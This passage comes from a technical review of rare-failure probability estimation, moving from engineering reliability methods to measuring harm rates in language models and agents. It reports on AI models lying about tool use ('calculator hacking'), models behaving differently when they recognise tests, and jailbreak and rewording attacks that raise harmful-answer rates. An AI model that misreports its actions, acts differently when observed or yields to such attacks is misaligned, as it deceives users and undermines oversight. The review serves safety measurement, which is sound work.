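Subset simulation uses no surrogate, but it can also miss a failure region. It keeps the inputs with the lowest g, and these may lead to a less likely failure region. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* demonstrates this on a system with two standard normal inputs that fails when x₁ exceeds 4 or x₂ exceeds 5. Nearly all failures come from x₁, since x₂ exceeds 5 about a hundred times less often than x₁ exceeds 4. But g drops to 0.3 by the time x₂ reaches 2, whereas along x₁ it stays at 0.5 or above until x₁ reaches 3.5. Once the threshold falls below 0.5, almost all the inputs it keeps have a high x₂. The chains started from them move towards the x₂ failure region, and few if any inputs remain near the x₁ region.

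The researchers ran subset simulation 10,000 times on this problem, with 500 inputs per level. The average estimate was within about 2% of the true value of 0.000032, but most estimates were far too low, and a few very high ones offset them. The typical error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 78. An engineer who ran the method once would probably have concluded that the system was much safer than it is.

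Their directional variant divides the input space into wedges spreading from the origin and gives each wedge its own series of thresholds, so a low g in one wedge can't eliminate the inputs in another. With a suitable division into two wedges, the typical error fell to a factor of about 3 for roughly the same number of runs. A division that put the common region and half of the rare one in the same wedge didn't help. Engineers therefore need some idea of where the failures are. Without one, they could use a wedge for every combination of input signs, but 20 inputs would require more than a million wedges.

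Missing a failure region doesn't always bias the estimate. On a second problem with four equally likely failure regions, ordinary subset simulation again failed to reach all four, yet it estimated the total probability slightly better than the directional variant did. The conditional probabilities were the same on the way to each region, so the estimate didn't depend on which regions the chains reached. The result would mislead only someone who wanted to know the different ways the system can fail.

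### Importance sampling guided by a surrogate

Engineers can also keep the surrogate but use it only to decide where to run the real system. Let π(x) be the surrogate's predicted probability that x fails, which for a Gaussian process is Φ(−μ(x)/σ(x)). The average of π(x) over inputs drawn from p is the surrogate's own estimate of the failure probability, P₀. It costs almost nothing to compute. The engineer then uses the proposal distribution

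q(x) = π(x) p(x) / P₀

Under this proposal, the importance weight p(x)/q(x) equals P₀/π(x), so the true failure probability is

P = P₀ × A, where A is the average of I(x)/π(x) over inputs drawn from q

The engineer estimates the correction factor A by running the real system on inputs drawn from q. Dubourg, Sudret and Deheeger published a method of this kind in 2013.

In the original one-sided example, the surrogate put the boundary at 3.39 after three runs and estimated the failure probability at 0.00035, which is 49% too high. If, for simplicity, π is 1 beyond 3.39 and 0 elsewhere, all the inputs drawn from q lie beyond 3.39, and about 67% of them really fail. The corrected estimate is 0.00035 × 0.67, or 0.00023, which matches the true probability. A hundred runs on inputs drawn from q would give a relative error of about 7%, while direct sampling would need about 860,000 runs for the same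 accuracy.

If π can only be 0 or 1, A cannot exceed 1, so the correction can lower the estimate but never raise it. If the surrogate had put the boundary at 3.6, no runs would have gone to the failures between 3.5 and 3.6, and the estimate would have left them out. Using predicted probabilities between 0 and 1 for π solves this problem near the boundary, because runs can then reach those failures. Each failure is weighted by 1/π, so one where π is 0.2 counts five times and can raise the estimate above P₀.

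Real runs correct the surrogate's errors only where the proposal distribution places them, so they don't solve the problem of a distant region. If the system also failed below −3.5, none of the hundred runs would go there, because the surrogate gives an input at −4 less than a one in ten billion chance of failing. A would still be about 0.67, and the estimate would be half the true value.

Methods that adapt the proposal can have the same problem. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, point out that an earlier combination of subset simulation and importance sampling moves a single proposal towards its highest-scoring sample, and so may concentrate on one failure region. Their method maintains several proposals and weights each sample using the proposals' average density.

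*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) addresses both the computation needed for the extra runs and the risk of missing a region. Most earlier methods use one set of runs to fit the surrogate and a separate set to estimate P, but this method uses every run for both. After each batch of five runs, it refits the Gaussian process and builds a new proposal from π. To keep exploring, it takes a shrinking share of the draws, at most 30%, directly from p.

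The final estimate adds a correction instead of multiplying by one. Let Î(x) be 1 where the surrogate predicts a failure and 0 elsewhere, and let w(x) be p(x) divided by the average density of all the proposals used so far. Then

P ≈ average of Î(x)w(x) over many cheap draws + average of (I(x) − Î(x))w(x) over the real runs

The second term is meant to remove the surrogate's bias, but a Gaussian process without a noise term matches every output used to fit it. I(x) and Î(x) therefore agree at those runs and the correction there is zero, so the term can reveal errors only at runs that the latest fit doesn't yet include. Sorokin and Rao (2023), in *Credible Intervals for Probability of Failure with Gaussian Processes*, warn more generally that using the same runs for the proposal and the estimate introduces bias.

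Even so, the method did well in tests with two to five inputs. On a function with four failure regions, the five starting runs missed three of them, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. It also needed fewer than 100 runs to estimate a rotating shaft's failure probability at 4.7 in a million.

Renganathan and Booth prove that their method will eventually find every region, because it never stops drawing from p, but this can take a long time. At most about 150 of the first 500 runs are exploratory. If a missed region has a probability of 0.00001 and the surrogate shows no sign of it, the chance that any of those 150 runs lands there is about 0.15%. A reasonable chance of finding it would take around 100,000 exploratory runs, and the surrogate was supposed to make that many runs unnecessary.

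### Credible intervals

Instead of correcting the surrogate, an engineer can report how far off it might be. Sorokin and Rao derive an interval for P from the surrogate's expected classification error. Let P̂ be the probability of the region where the surrogate predicts failure, and let e be the average of Φ(−U(x)) over inputs drawn from p. This e is the probability that a random input has the wrong predicted sign, according to the surrogate. The expected distance between P and P̂ can't be larger than e, because P̂ is wrong only to the extent that inputs are on the wrong side. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of at most e exceeds e/α with probability at most α. So

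P̂ − e/α ≤ P ≤ P̂ + e/α

with probability at least 1 − α. For a 95% interval, the margin is 20 times e.

The interval is wide. Yeh's stopping rule requires e to be at most 2% of P̂, which allows a 95% interval to extend up to 40% either side of the estimate. On five test functions with known answers, the intervals of Sorokin and Rao always contained the true value, and the actual error was usually at most a tenth of the margin. But the lowest failure probability among the five was 0.0074, so these tests provide little evidence about rare failures.

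The derivation also assumes that the system is a random draw from the Gaussian process with the chosen kernel and parameters, and the 95% refers to systems drawn that way. If the surrogate assigns little uncertainty to a region it has wrongly classified as safe, that region adds almost nothing to e. In the worst of the 17 analyses that met Yeh's rule, the true probability was 2.6 times the estimate, far outside a margin of 40%.

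### Deliberately conservative estimates

Safety regulators often care more about a reliable upper bound than about the best estimate. Engineers can prove such a bound if they know enough about the shape of g. Suppose g can't change by more than L for each unit of distance between inputs, a condition called Lipschitz continuity. If g is 6.5 at −3 and L is 1, no input within 6.5 of −3 can fail, so that single run would rule out a second failure region anywhere between −9.5 and −3.5. But a system whose second failure region began at −3.5 would need an L of at least 13, and with L = 13 the same run rules out failure only between −3.5 and −2.5.

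Bousquet describes an algorithm that divides the input space into cubes, runs the system at their centres and splits the cubes it can't yet classify. The upper bound is the total probability of all the cubes not yet proved safe. With one input and 32 runs, the algorithm gave an upper bound of 0.0025 for a probability of 0.0021. But with d inputs and n runs, the guaranteed gap between the upper and lower bounds shrinks only as n^(−1/(d−1)), so with 11 inputs, halving it takes about 1,000 times as many runs. The engineer must also still know L.

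Engineers can also use monotonicity. If a heavier load can only make failure more likely, a beam that survives one load will survive all lighter ones. Each safe run then shows that all milder conditions are safe, and each failure shows that all harsher ones also lead to failure. These results bound the failure probability without a surrogate, but the bounds loosen as inputs are added. For a probability of 0.0001, 200 runs gave an upper bound of 0.0002 with three inputs, and 250 runs gave 0.0006 with five. In another example with six inputs, the bound was 12 times the true value of 0.001.

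When g has no such known shape, engineers can shift the surrogate's predictions towards failure by an amount based on its errors on real runs. Bousquet tried this with small neural networks on a function with a failure probability of 0.001. With four inputs, the "upper bounds" averaged 0.0062, about six times the true value, yet 34% of them were below it. With two inputs, 18% were below the true value.

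A theorem guarantees that a suitable shift is conservative with high probability if the engineer draws a large enough separate test set from p. For the guarantee to fail no more often than the system does, the test set must contain about 8,300 runs when the failure probability is 0.01 and about 17 million when it is 0.00001. Direct sampling needs fewer runs, ten million, to estimate the smaller probability with a 10% error.

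## Over which inputs is the probability of harm defined?

To estimate the chance that a bridge will fail, engineers need distributions for a handful of physical quantities they can measure, such as wind speed, traffic load and the strength of the steel. They still have to extrapolate, since the strongest wind in a bridge's lifetime may exceed anything on record, but the measurements limit how wrong their estimates can be.

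The input to a language model is a sequence of tokens that may include a question, an earlier conversation, files and web search results. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of only 20 tokens. Most long prompts occur just once, so testers can't estimate their probabilities by counting. They have to choose an input distribution, and the same model can fail often under one distribution and almost never under another.

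### The operational profile

Testers of ordinary software face the same choice, and they usually imitate the way customers use the program. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, define statistical testing as running randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. These probabilities are called the operational profile. They note that only this kind of testing directly supports an estimate of reliability. Statistical testing also tends to reveal the most frequent failures first, which helps with debugging but leaves rare catastrophes until last.

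Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. They argue that benchmark scores can't support claims about reliability, because benchmark designers choose questions to compare models and don't try to match the proportions in which users ask them. Their own method divides tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and weights each domain's failure probability by its share of use:

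P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ

Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 legal questions and one in 100,000 coding questions. If a law firm asks it 90% legal questions and 10% coding questions, P is about 0.0009. If a software company asks the same model 1% legal questions and 99% coding questions, P is about 0.00002, which is about 45 times lower.

A profile must also specify what counts as one input, which could be a message, a conversation or everything since the system last restarted. If each message independently has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, a conversation of 100 messages has about a one in 1,000 chance of containing at least one failure.

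### Six possible input distributions

The estimation methods need different things from the input distribution. Direct sampling and AK-MCS only require a way to draw inputs from it. Importance sampling also requires the probability of each input, at least relative to its probability under the proposal distribution. Subset simulation requires a way to make small changes to an input that preserves the input distribution.

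| Input distribution | Can the tester calculate an input's probability? | Does it resemble real use? | Could a surrogate work on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random tokens | Yes, exactly | No | Difficult, since the inputs have no natural scale |
| Fixed pool of test prompts | Yes, by assigning weights | Only if the pool does | Yes, to predict results for untested prompts |
| Prompt generator or grammar | Usually | Depends on the generator | Yes, if a few variables control the prompt |
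| Random vectors mapped to prompts | Yes, for the vectors | No | Possibly, since the inputs are numbers |
| Mixture of ordinary and adversarial users | Only if it is known for both groups | Partly | Perhaps separately for each group |
| Recorded or simulated traffic | No, but the tester can draw samples | Yes, for past use | Yes, to choose which recorded inputs to test |

When a prompt's tokens are drawn independently, its probability is easy to calculate as the product of the tokens' probabilities. Wu and Hilton use eight such distributions. But prompts drawn from these distributions are mostly gibberish, so the failure rate on them provides little evidence about the failure rate on requests from people.

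A fixed pool is as realistic as the prompts in it, and a surrogate can classify the untested prompts just as AK-MCS classifies candidates. But if the target model always gives the same answer to a prompt, the smallest nonzero failure probability that a pool of 10,000 equally weighted prompts can produce is one in 10,000. The weights are also often arbitrary. For example, Angell and colleagues report a percentage of 313 harmful requests, which counts each request equally, although some are surely far more common than others.

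Generators avoid the size limit. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic templates can produce an enormous number of problems, each with a probability determined by the random choices of names and numbers. The numbers could serve as inputs to a surrogate, much like loads on a beam. A language model can also act as the generator, in which case a prompt's probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. These prompts will probably read naturally, but the generator's training and instructions determine how often each kind of prompt appears, and those frequencies may be far from the ones among actual users.

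The random vectors that Eshra and colleagues turn into prompts are the closest match to an engineer's inputs, since they are lists of independent standard normal numbers. The vectors are converted into text using the token embeddings of a language model, called the mapping model, and each mapping model produces a different prompt distribution. The estimates varied substantially with the choice of mapping model, and Eshra and colleagues describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a behaviour occurs in deployment.

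### Simulating a deployment

Developers who want to estimate the rate of harm in actual use can start from recorded conversations. Williams and colleagues had an unreleased model write new replies in conversations with its predecessor, and used the share of replies that graders flagged to forecast the rate after release. After the release, they applied the same graders, with unchanged instructions, to real conversations. OpenAI now includes such simulations in its safety review before releases, alongside red teaming and targeted tests.

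The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 forecasts for three model releases, the predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, and a forecast that nothing would change might also have correlated well.

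The comparison with a forecast of no change is therefore more informative. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did best where behaviour changed: among the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it won eight. These examples are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model | Simulated GPT-5.4 | Observed GPT-5.4 |
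|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the largest error for that model. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own production conversations. The inputs then came from the right distribution, so any remaining difference from the production rate had to come from the way they ran the model. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulated environment had matched production perfectly, using the older model's conversations would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5.

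The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes. The forecasts also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the sample left out business accounts, API traffic, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Some of these omissions could matter a great deal for catastrophic misuse, since someone planning an attack may well choose the more private settings.

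Realistic inputs are also less likely to reveal that a model is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, which changes the chance of failure for the same request. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional evaluations but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of test awareness, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

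The simulation becomes imprecise at failure rates well above one in ten million. The GPT-5.4 forecasts used about 200,000 conversations with the previous model, so the predicted rate for extremism corresponds to only two or three flagged replies. Counting error alone makes such a forecast uncertain by more than half its value. The researchers suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to produce failures, as in importance sampling.

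A surrogate could help because developers have far more recorded conversations than they can rerun and grade. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations and the developer has 100 million, so about ten would produce the failure. If a classifier that takes little compute marked 100,000 conversations as risky and these included all ten, rerunning them would find about ten failures. The same number of randomly chosen conversations would have a 1% chance of containing one. But the developer would miss any failures outside the marked group unless they also sampled the rest, and reweighting the recorded conversations cannot reveal a failure that needs an input nobody has sent yet.

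Outside researchers can't access private conversations, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. For three recent models, the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of about three on average, although the conversations were two to three years old. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, which use tools to carry out longer tasks. Two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, so the sample had little in common with such tasks.

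### Certifying risk over conversations

A tester can also define a distribution over whole conversations and put a confidence interval on the failure probability. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, did this for conversations that aim at a harmful goal, such as instructions for making a toxin. Their main experiments cover 28 chemical and biological scenarios and 40 cybercrime scenarios. For each one, they used language models to write 100 less obviously harmful questions on related subjects, and they linked questions with similar meanings in a graph. They then generated conversations in four ways:

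- Pick questions at random, with a 20% chance of adding a jailbreak (text designed to get past the model's safeguards) to each.
- Follow a path of linked questions.
- Follow such a path, but end with a question close to the harmful goal.
- Move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses.

In each case the next question depends only on the current one, the questions already used and, for the adaptive attacker, whether the model refused. This makes the process a Markov chain with known probabilities. The researchers sampled 50 conversations per scenario and method, and GPT-4o judged whether any reply revealed the harmful information. They calculated 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals for the failure probability, which exclude values that would make the observed number of failures unusually high or low.

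The worst input distribution differed between models. In the cybercrime scenarios, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and jailbreaks, and 19.5% to 46.7% with the adaptive attacker. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with random questions and jailbreaks (72.1% to 93.5%) than with the adaptive attacker (54.3% to 81.3%). Comparing two models on only one kind of attack could therefore exaggerate or hide the difference between them.

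The certificates don't show how often a member of the public would receive dangerous information, because every conversation pursues a harmful goal and the researchers chose questions with equal probability for convenience. Fifty conversations are also far too few to assess rare failures. Even if none of them produces harm, the interval for the probability of harm extends to 7.1%. Fifty were enough for Wang and colleagues because the failures they studied were common.

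### If users or attackers change

An estimate for last month's inputs may not apply next month, because users find new tasks for a model, developers give it new tools, and attackers look for inputs on which it fails. These changes could, in principle, make any estimate from a fixed distribution obsolete.

If a change in usage makes no input more than c times as likely as before, the failure probability grows by at most a factor of c, because each term in the sum p(x)h(x) grows by at most that factor. When ordinary use changes gradually, c may stay small for the inputs that can cause failures. But if a particular jailbreak appears in one message in a billion and its publication raises that share to one in 100,000, then c is 10,000 for those inputs, and the failures they cause become 10,000 times more frequent. If nobody had used the jailbreak before, its earlier probability was zero, so no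 finite c bounds the increase.

The OpenAI results suggest that ordinary changes in usage are manageable for fairly common failures in chat. Using older conversations caused errors of at most a factor of 2.5 for GPT-5.4, and even WildChat remained quite informative. But usage fluctuates. The typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week for a single model than between successive models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues recommend using the most recent traffic, and they warn that their results don't show that forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

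Testers can deal with the uncertainty by reporting a range of failure probabilities over several distributions, as Wang and colleagues do for their four kinds of conversation. They don't need to test mixtures of those distributions separately, because a mixture's failure probability is the weighted average of its components' failure probabilities and so can't be higher than the highest of them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues similarly report the range of results across a set of plausible initial beliefs that an analyst might hold about a model's reliability. But such ranges cover only the possibilities that the tester thought to include, which is a serious weakness against inventive attackers.

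Another approach is to make the proportion of attackers an explicit variable. Let η be the share of inputs that come from attackers, b the failure probability on those inputs and a the failure probability on all others. Then

P = (1 − η)a + ηb

If monitoring later shows a different η, the developer can update P without running the model again. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula that treats a as negligible. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) similarly assumes that harmless prompts never lead to a jailbreak.

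Leaving out a works when attacks are common enough. Suppose a = 0.00001 and b = 0.1. If attackers send one input in 1,000, they cause about ten times as many failures as everyone else. If they send one in 100,000, ordinary users cause ten times as many failures as attackers, and leaving out a makes the estimate 11 times too low.

The harder problem is b, which depends on the attackers' methods and can rise suddenly. *SCARCE* had to recalibrate its estimator when it switched to another style of attack. A formula with an adjustable η therefore handles a change in the number of attackers much better than a change in their skill. A recent sample of traffic seems a reasonable basis for estimating the probability of harm in ordinary chat, but an estimate for deliberate misuse covers only known attacks and needs updating whenever somebody finds a better one.

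### Agents and their later inputs

Agents make the input distribution harder to define even without attackers. An agent might read a file, edit it, run a program and then respond to an error message. Its edit partly determines which error message it receives, so its later inputs depend on its earlier actions. Let Hₜ be everything that has happened before step t, aₜ the agent's action and oₜ the response from its tools or users. The probability of a particular run is

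p(x₀) × M(a₁ | H₁) × E(o₁ | H₁, a₁) × M(a₂ | H₂) × E(o₂ | H₂, a₂) × …

Here p is the distribution of starting tasks, M gives the agent's probability of taking each action, and E gives the environment's probability of each response. The tester must specify both p and E. Two agents that start with the same tasks will usually receive different inputs after a few steps, so inputs recorded from one agent aren't a fair sample of the other's.

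Importance sampling can still work without a formula for E. If the tester runs a less safe agent on the same tasks in the same environment, p and E cancel from the weights, leaving only the ratio of the two agents' action probabilities. But the tester still needs an environment in which to run the agents, and letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

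Testers therefore simulate some of the tools. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents. The agents can search the real knowledge base, but any tool that would change something returns an artificial response. These tests caught failed tool calls before customers encountered them, but they can't reveal failures that depend on lasting changes to an account or on what the bank's other systems do next.

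Williams and colleagues tried a more elaborate simulation with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees, in which one run can involve hundreds of tool calls. A language model predicted each tool's response and could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about what guessing would produce.

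That is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the detector, so the two may have had the same blind spots. The original run is also a less useful guide when the new agent takes a different path, and a rare catastrophe might well begin with an action that no earlier agent has taken.

Agents that remember earlier tasks also complicate the statistics. The usual error formulas assume independent runs, which is why Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that start in a fresh session. Suppose a tester finds 100 failures, all from ten long sessions, and in each session an early mistake led to the later failures. The relative error is then closer to 32% than to 10%, because the tester has observed only ten independent events.

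## Does a language model have a failure boundary that a surrogate can learn?

A surrogate saves runs by using the results at some inputs to predict the results at others. Engineers' surrogate methods work best under five conditions:

- The performance function is graded, so a safe run shows how close the system came to failing.
- Nearby inputs give similar results.
- Only a few dimensions of the input affect failure.
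- The failures lie in a few regions.
- Running the same input twice gives the same result.

A simulated beam usually meets all five conditions, but a chatbot that receives raw text and gets a yes-or-no verdict from a judge may meet none. Researchers can bring the chatbot closer to meeting them by describing the prompts and replies with better-chosen numbers, so whether it has a failure boundary that a surrogate can learn depends partly on which numbers they use.

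### How close a reply came to failure

In the earlier example of a system that fails when x exceeds 3.5, the first two runs gave g = 6.5 at −3 and g = 0.5 at 3, and the difference pointed the Gaussian process towards larger x. A yes-or-no judge would have marked both runs as safe, so the tester would have had to find the first failure by chance, which takes about 4,300 direct samples on average. Even after a failure at 4.5, the tester would know only that the boundary lies between 3 and 4.5. Getting within 0.03 of it by repeatedly halving that gap would take five more runs, whereas one was enough with the graded function.

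Language models offer several substitutes for g. The most exact one applies when failure means producing one particular token. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit. So a tester can set

g(x) = (highest logit among the other tokens) − (logit of the forbidden token)

This margin falls below zero exactly when the model chooses the forbidden token. But most harmful replies are whole paragraphs that no single token defines. Angell and colleagues note that earlier forecasting work instead used the probability of one hand-written harmful answer. This probability is also graded, but a model can be very unlikely to produce that exact wording and still quite likely to produce another harmful answer.

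A judge model can score a reply however it is worded. In *SCARCE*, Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to recognise unsafe content, and counted a jailbreak when its probability that a reply was unsafe exceeded 0.80, so g is 0.80 minus that probability. The sign of g matches the definition of failure, but its size measures the judge's confidence about the finished text, so a model that nearly complied before refusing can get the same score as one that was never going to comply.

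Severity scores have a similar weakness when they are coarse. With the five-level score that Angell and colleagues used for harmful requests, every reply that scores 0 has g = 0.75, however close the model came to answering. For sycophancy, they had another model score each reply from 0 to 100 for both sycophancy and coherence, and counted a failure when both scores reached 50. The matching performance function is

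g = max(50 − sycophancy, 50 − coherence)

It takes the larger value because both conditions must hold, while the four-branch function takes the smallest because one failed component is enough.

A severity score is most useful when a system must pass through mild failures to reach serious ones. Runaway length works this way, since a reply can't reach 4,000 tokens without passing 3,900. But a model can give very dangerous advice without first giving slightly dangerous advice.

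### When the same prompt gives different replies

Angell and colleagues show two replies by Llama-3.1-8B to the same request for help with forging a passport. One begins "I can't provide" and scores 0, while the other begins "I can provide" and scores 0.75. When outputs are random like this, g has no single value at a given prompt, and a Gaussian process that matches every output exactly will fit steep slopes to the random variation.

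The usual remedy is to add a noise variance τ² to the model, which replaces K with K + τ²I in the formulas for the mean and variance, where I is the identity matrix. *Reliability analysis for data-driven noisy models using active learning* (2024) applies Gaussian process regression to noisy performance functions and stops after a fixed number of runs. But averaging out the noise can hide failures. Suppose one prompt always gets a severity score of 10, and another gets 0 nine times in ten and 100 otherwise. Both average 10, but with a failure threshold of 50, only the second prompt ever leads to a failure.

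When a model's outputs are random, the surrogate has to learn h(x), the probability that the response to prompt x is harmful. Engineers use the same function for simulations with random results, though *AL-SPCE* (2025) notes that they have developed few methods for such cases. *Reliability analysis for non-deterministic limit-states using stochastic emulators* (2024) gives the example of a wind turbine whose design is fixed while the wind varies.

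The boundary is then a level set, the inputs where h(x) equals a chosen value c. Each c gives a different boundary, and none of them determines P. Suppose 99.9% of prompts have h = 0.00001 and the other 0.1% have h = 0.01. Each group contributes about 0.00001 to P, but no prompt reaches a boundary at h = 0.5.

This removes much of the advantage of AK-MCS, which only has to predict the sign of g correctly. A surrogate for h has to predict its size accurately, because a prediction that is double the true value adds twice as much as it should to the estimate. Each training example also takes more work, since measuring an h of 0.0001 to within 10% by direct sampling takes about a million replies to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues' importance-sampling estimator can estimate probabilities of that order from 500 replies, which makes collecting the training data more realistic.

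Greedy decoding or a fixed random seed would make the results repeatable, but would miss failures that appear only in other samples.

### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues also tested whether similar prompts have similar harm probabilities. They had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. The rewrites generally kept the original meaning. The researchers then estimated the harm probability for each version. These are their results for one request:

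| Target model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewrites | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00000093 | 0.19 | About 200,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00000013 | 0.28 | About 2 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0002 | 0.45 | About 2,000 |

The effect of a typical rewording is smaller than the table suggests, because the table shows the highest of 25 estimates. The smallest probabilities are also rough, because importance sampling underestimates them when it misses the main route to a harmful answer. But direct sampling confirmed that wording has a large effect. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers drew 100 replies to each original and 100 to its worst rewrite. The share of requests with at least one harmful reply rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

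Such differences would cause large errors in a surrogate that measures distance by meaning, because it would treat all the versions as nearly the same input and predict the same h for each with high confidence. For the request in the table, even if Phi-4 never gave a harmful answer to the other 24 rewrites, its average over all 25 would be 0.0076, about 8,000 times the value for the original wording.

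The experiment still does not rule out every measure of distance. Two sentences with the same meaning can have few tokens in common, and the model may process them quite differently. The two replies about the passport diverge at "can't" and "can". The gap between the logits of those two tokens changes continuously with the model's activations, even though the outcome jumps from harmless to harmful when a model that decodes greedily switches from one to the other. A surrogate that used activations might therefore be able to learn from this gradual change, but Angell and colleagues didn't test this.

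### Hundreds of dimensions

Activations and embeddings bring a problem of their own, because they contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. Take two random points with 200 standard normal coordinates. The squared difference in each coordinate averages 2, so the squared distance is about 400 and the distance about 20. With the squared-exponential kernel from earlier and a length scale of 1, the correlation between the outputs at these points is

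exp(−20²/2) = exp(−200) ≈ 10^(−87)

A run then doesn't change the prediction at any other candidate. The predicted mean stays at m and the standard deviation at s, so U equals |m|/s for every candidate not yet run. If m is positive and this ratio is at least 2, AK-MCS stops immediately and predicts that every remaining candidate is safe. If the ratio is lower, U gives no basis for choosing one candidate over another, and the method runs every candidate in the pool.

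The problem begins well below 200 dimensions. *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi, 2024) considers a Gaussian process with inputs between 0 and 1 and a length scale of 0.5. In 24 dimensions, even 5,000 runs are almost independent of one another under this process.

Hvarfner and colleagues increased the length scale in proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions. With ℓ = √200, or about 14, the correlation in the example becomes exp(−1), or 0.37, and the same rule gives 0.37 in any number of dimensions. They used the rule for Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the input with the best output, and the standard method then worked well in thousands of dimensions. *BO-Arena* (2026) calls this arguably the simplest solution so far. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*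 (2026) likewise attributes much of the earlier failure to how researchers configured their Gaussian processes, and questions whether they should fit a separate length scale to each dimension when they have few runs.

A longer length scale helps only if the function changes that slowly. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) took this assumption to its extreme in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*. They projected the inputs onto a sphere and used linear surrogates, which matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions.

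That success is only weak evidence that surrogates can estimate failure probabilities in so many dimensions. An optimiser needs to find only one good input, but estimating a failure probability requires the right sign for nearly all the likely inputs around the boundary. A plain linear surrogate has a flat boundary, so for standard normal inputs it returns Φ(−β) and makes the same errors as FORM. Even a linear function of 200 inputs has 201 coefficients, which take at least 201 runs to determine.

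A better solution is to find a few features that predict failure. If only two of the 200 coordinates matter and the tester knows which two, the typical distance between runs falls to about 2. With a length scale of 1, the correlation is then exp(−2), or 0.14, so the surrogate can learn from nearby runs again.

The surrogate can learn h(z), the share of inputs with features z that fail, even if z doesn't completely determine the outcome. P is the average of h(z) over the input distribution. Any input details that z leaves out then have the same effect as randomness in the model's output. Failures whose features look ordinary are still difficult to estimate. If one in 100,000 ordinary-looking inputs fails, measuring that share takes as many runs as direct sampling.

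### Methods for jumps and yes-or-no results

Some engineering simulations also jump from one result to another or return only a category. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) covers performance functions of this kind. The approach, as described by Vořechovský (2025), in *Reliability analysis of performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling*, uses a nearest-neighbour surrogate, which gives each input the result of the closest run. It chooses the next run by computing, for each candidate c,

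ψ = √(f(c) f(s)) × l^d

Here s is the closest existing run to c, l is the distance between them, f is the probability density, and d is the number of dimensions. The score estimates the probability contained in the region that the new run would classify. Some candidates lie near existing runs with different results, to refine the boundary. Others lie on spheres at increasing distances from the origin, each with a tenth as much probability outside it as the one before, so the search also covers unexplored directions.

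This method doesn't need a smooth or graded output, but Vořechovský reports that the number of exploratory points increases dramatically with dimension. In 200 standard normal dimensions, the closest of 1,000 random runs to a candidate is typically about 17 away, compared with 20 for an average run, so its result is little better than any other run's for predicting the candidate's. His newer version replaces the nearest-neighbour surrogate with a Gaussian process, which works better in more dimensions but again needs a smooth, graded g.

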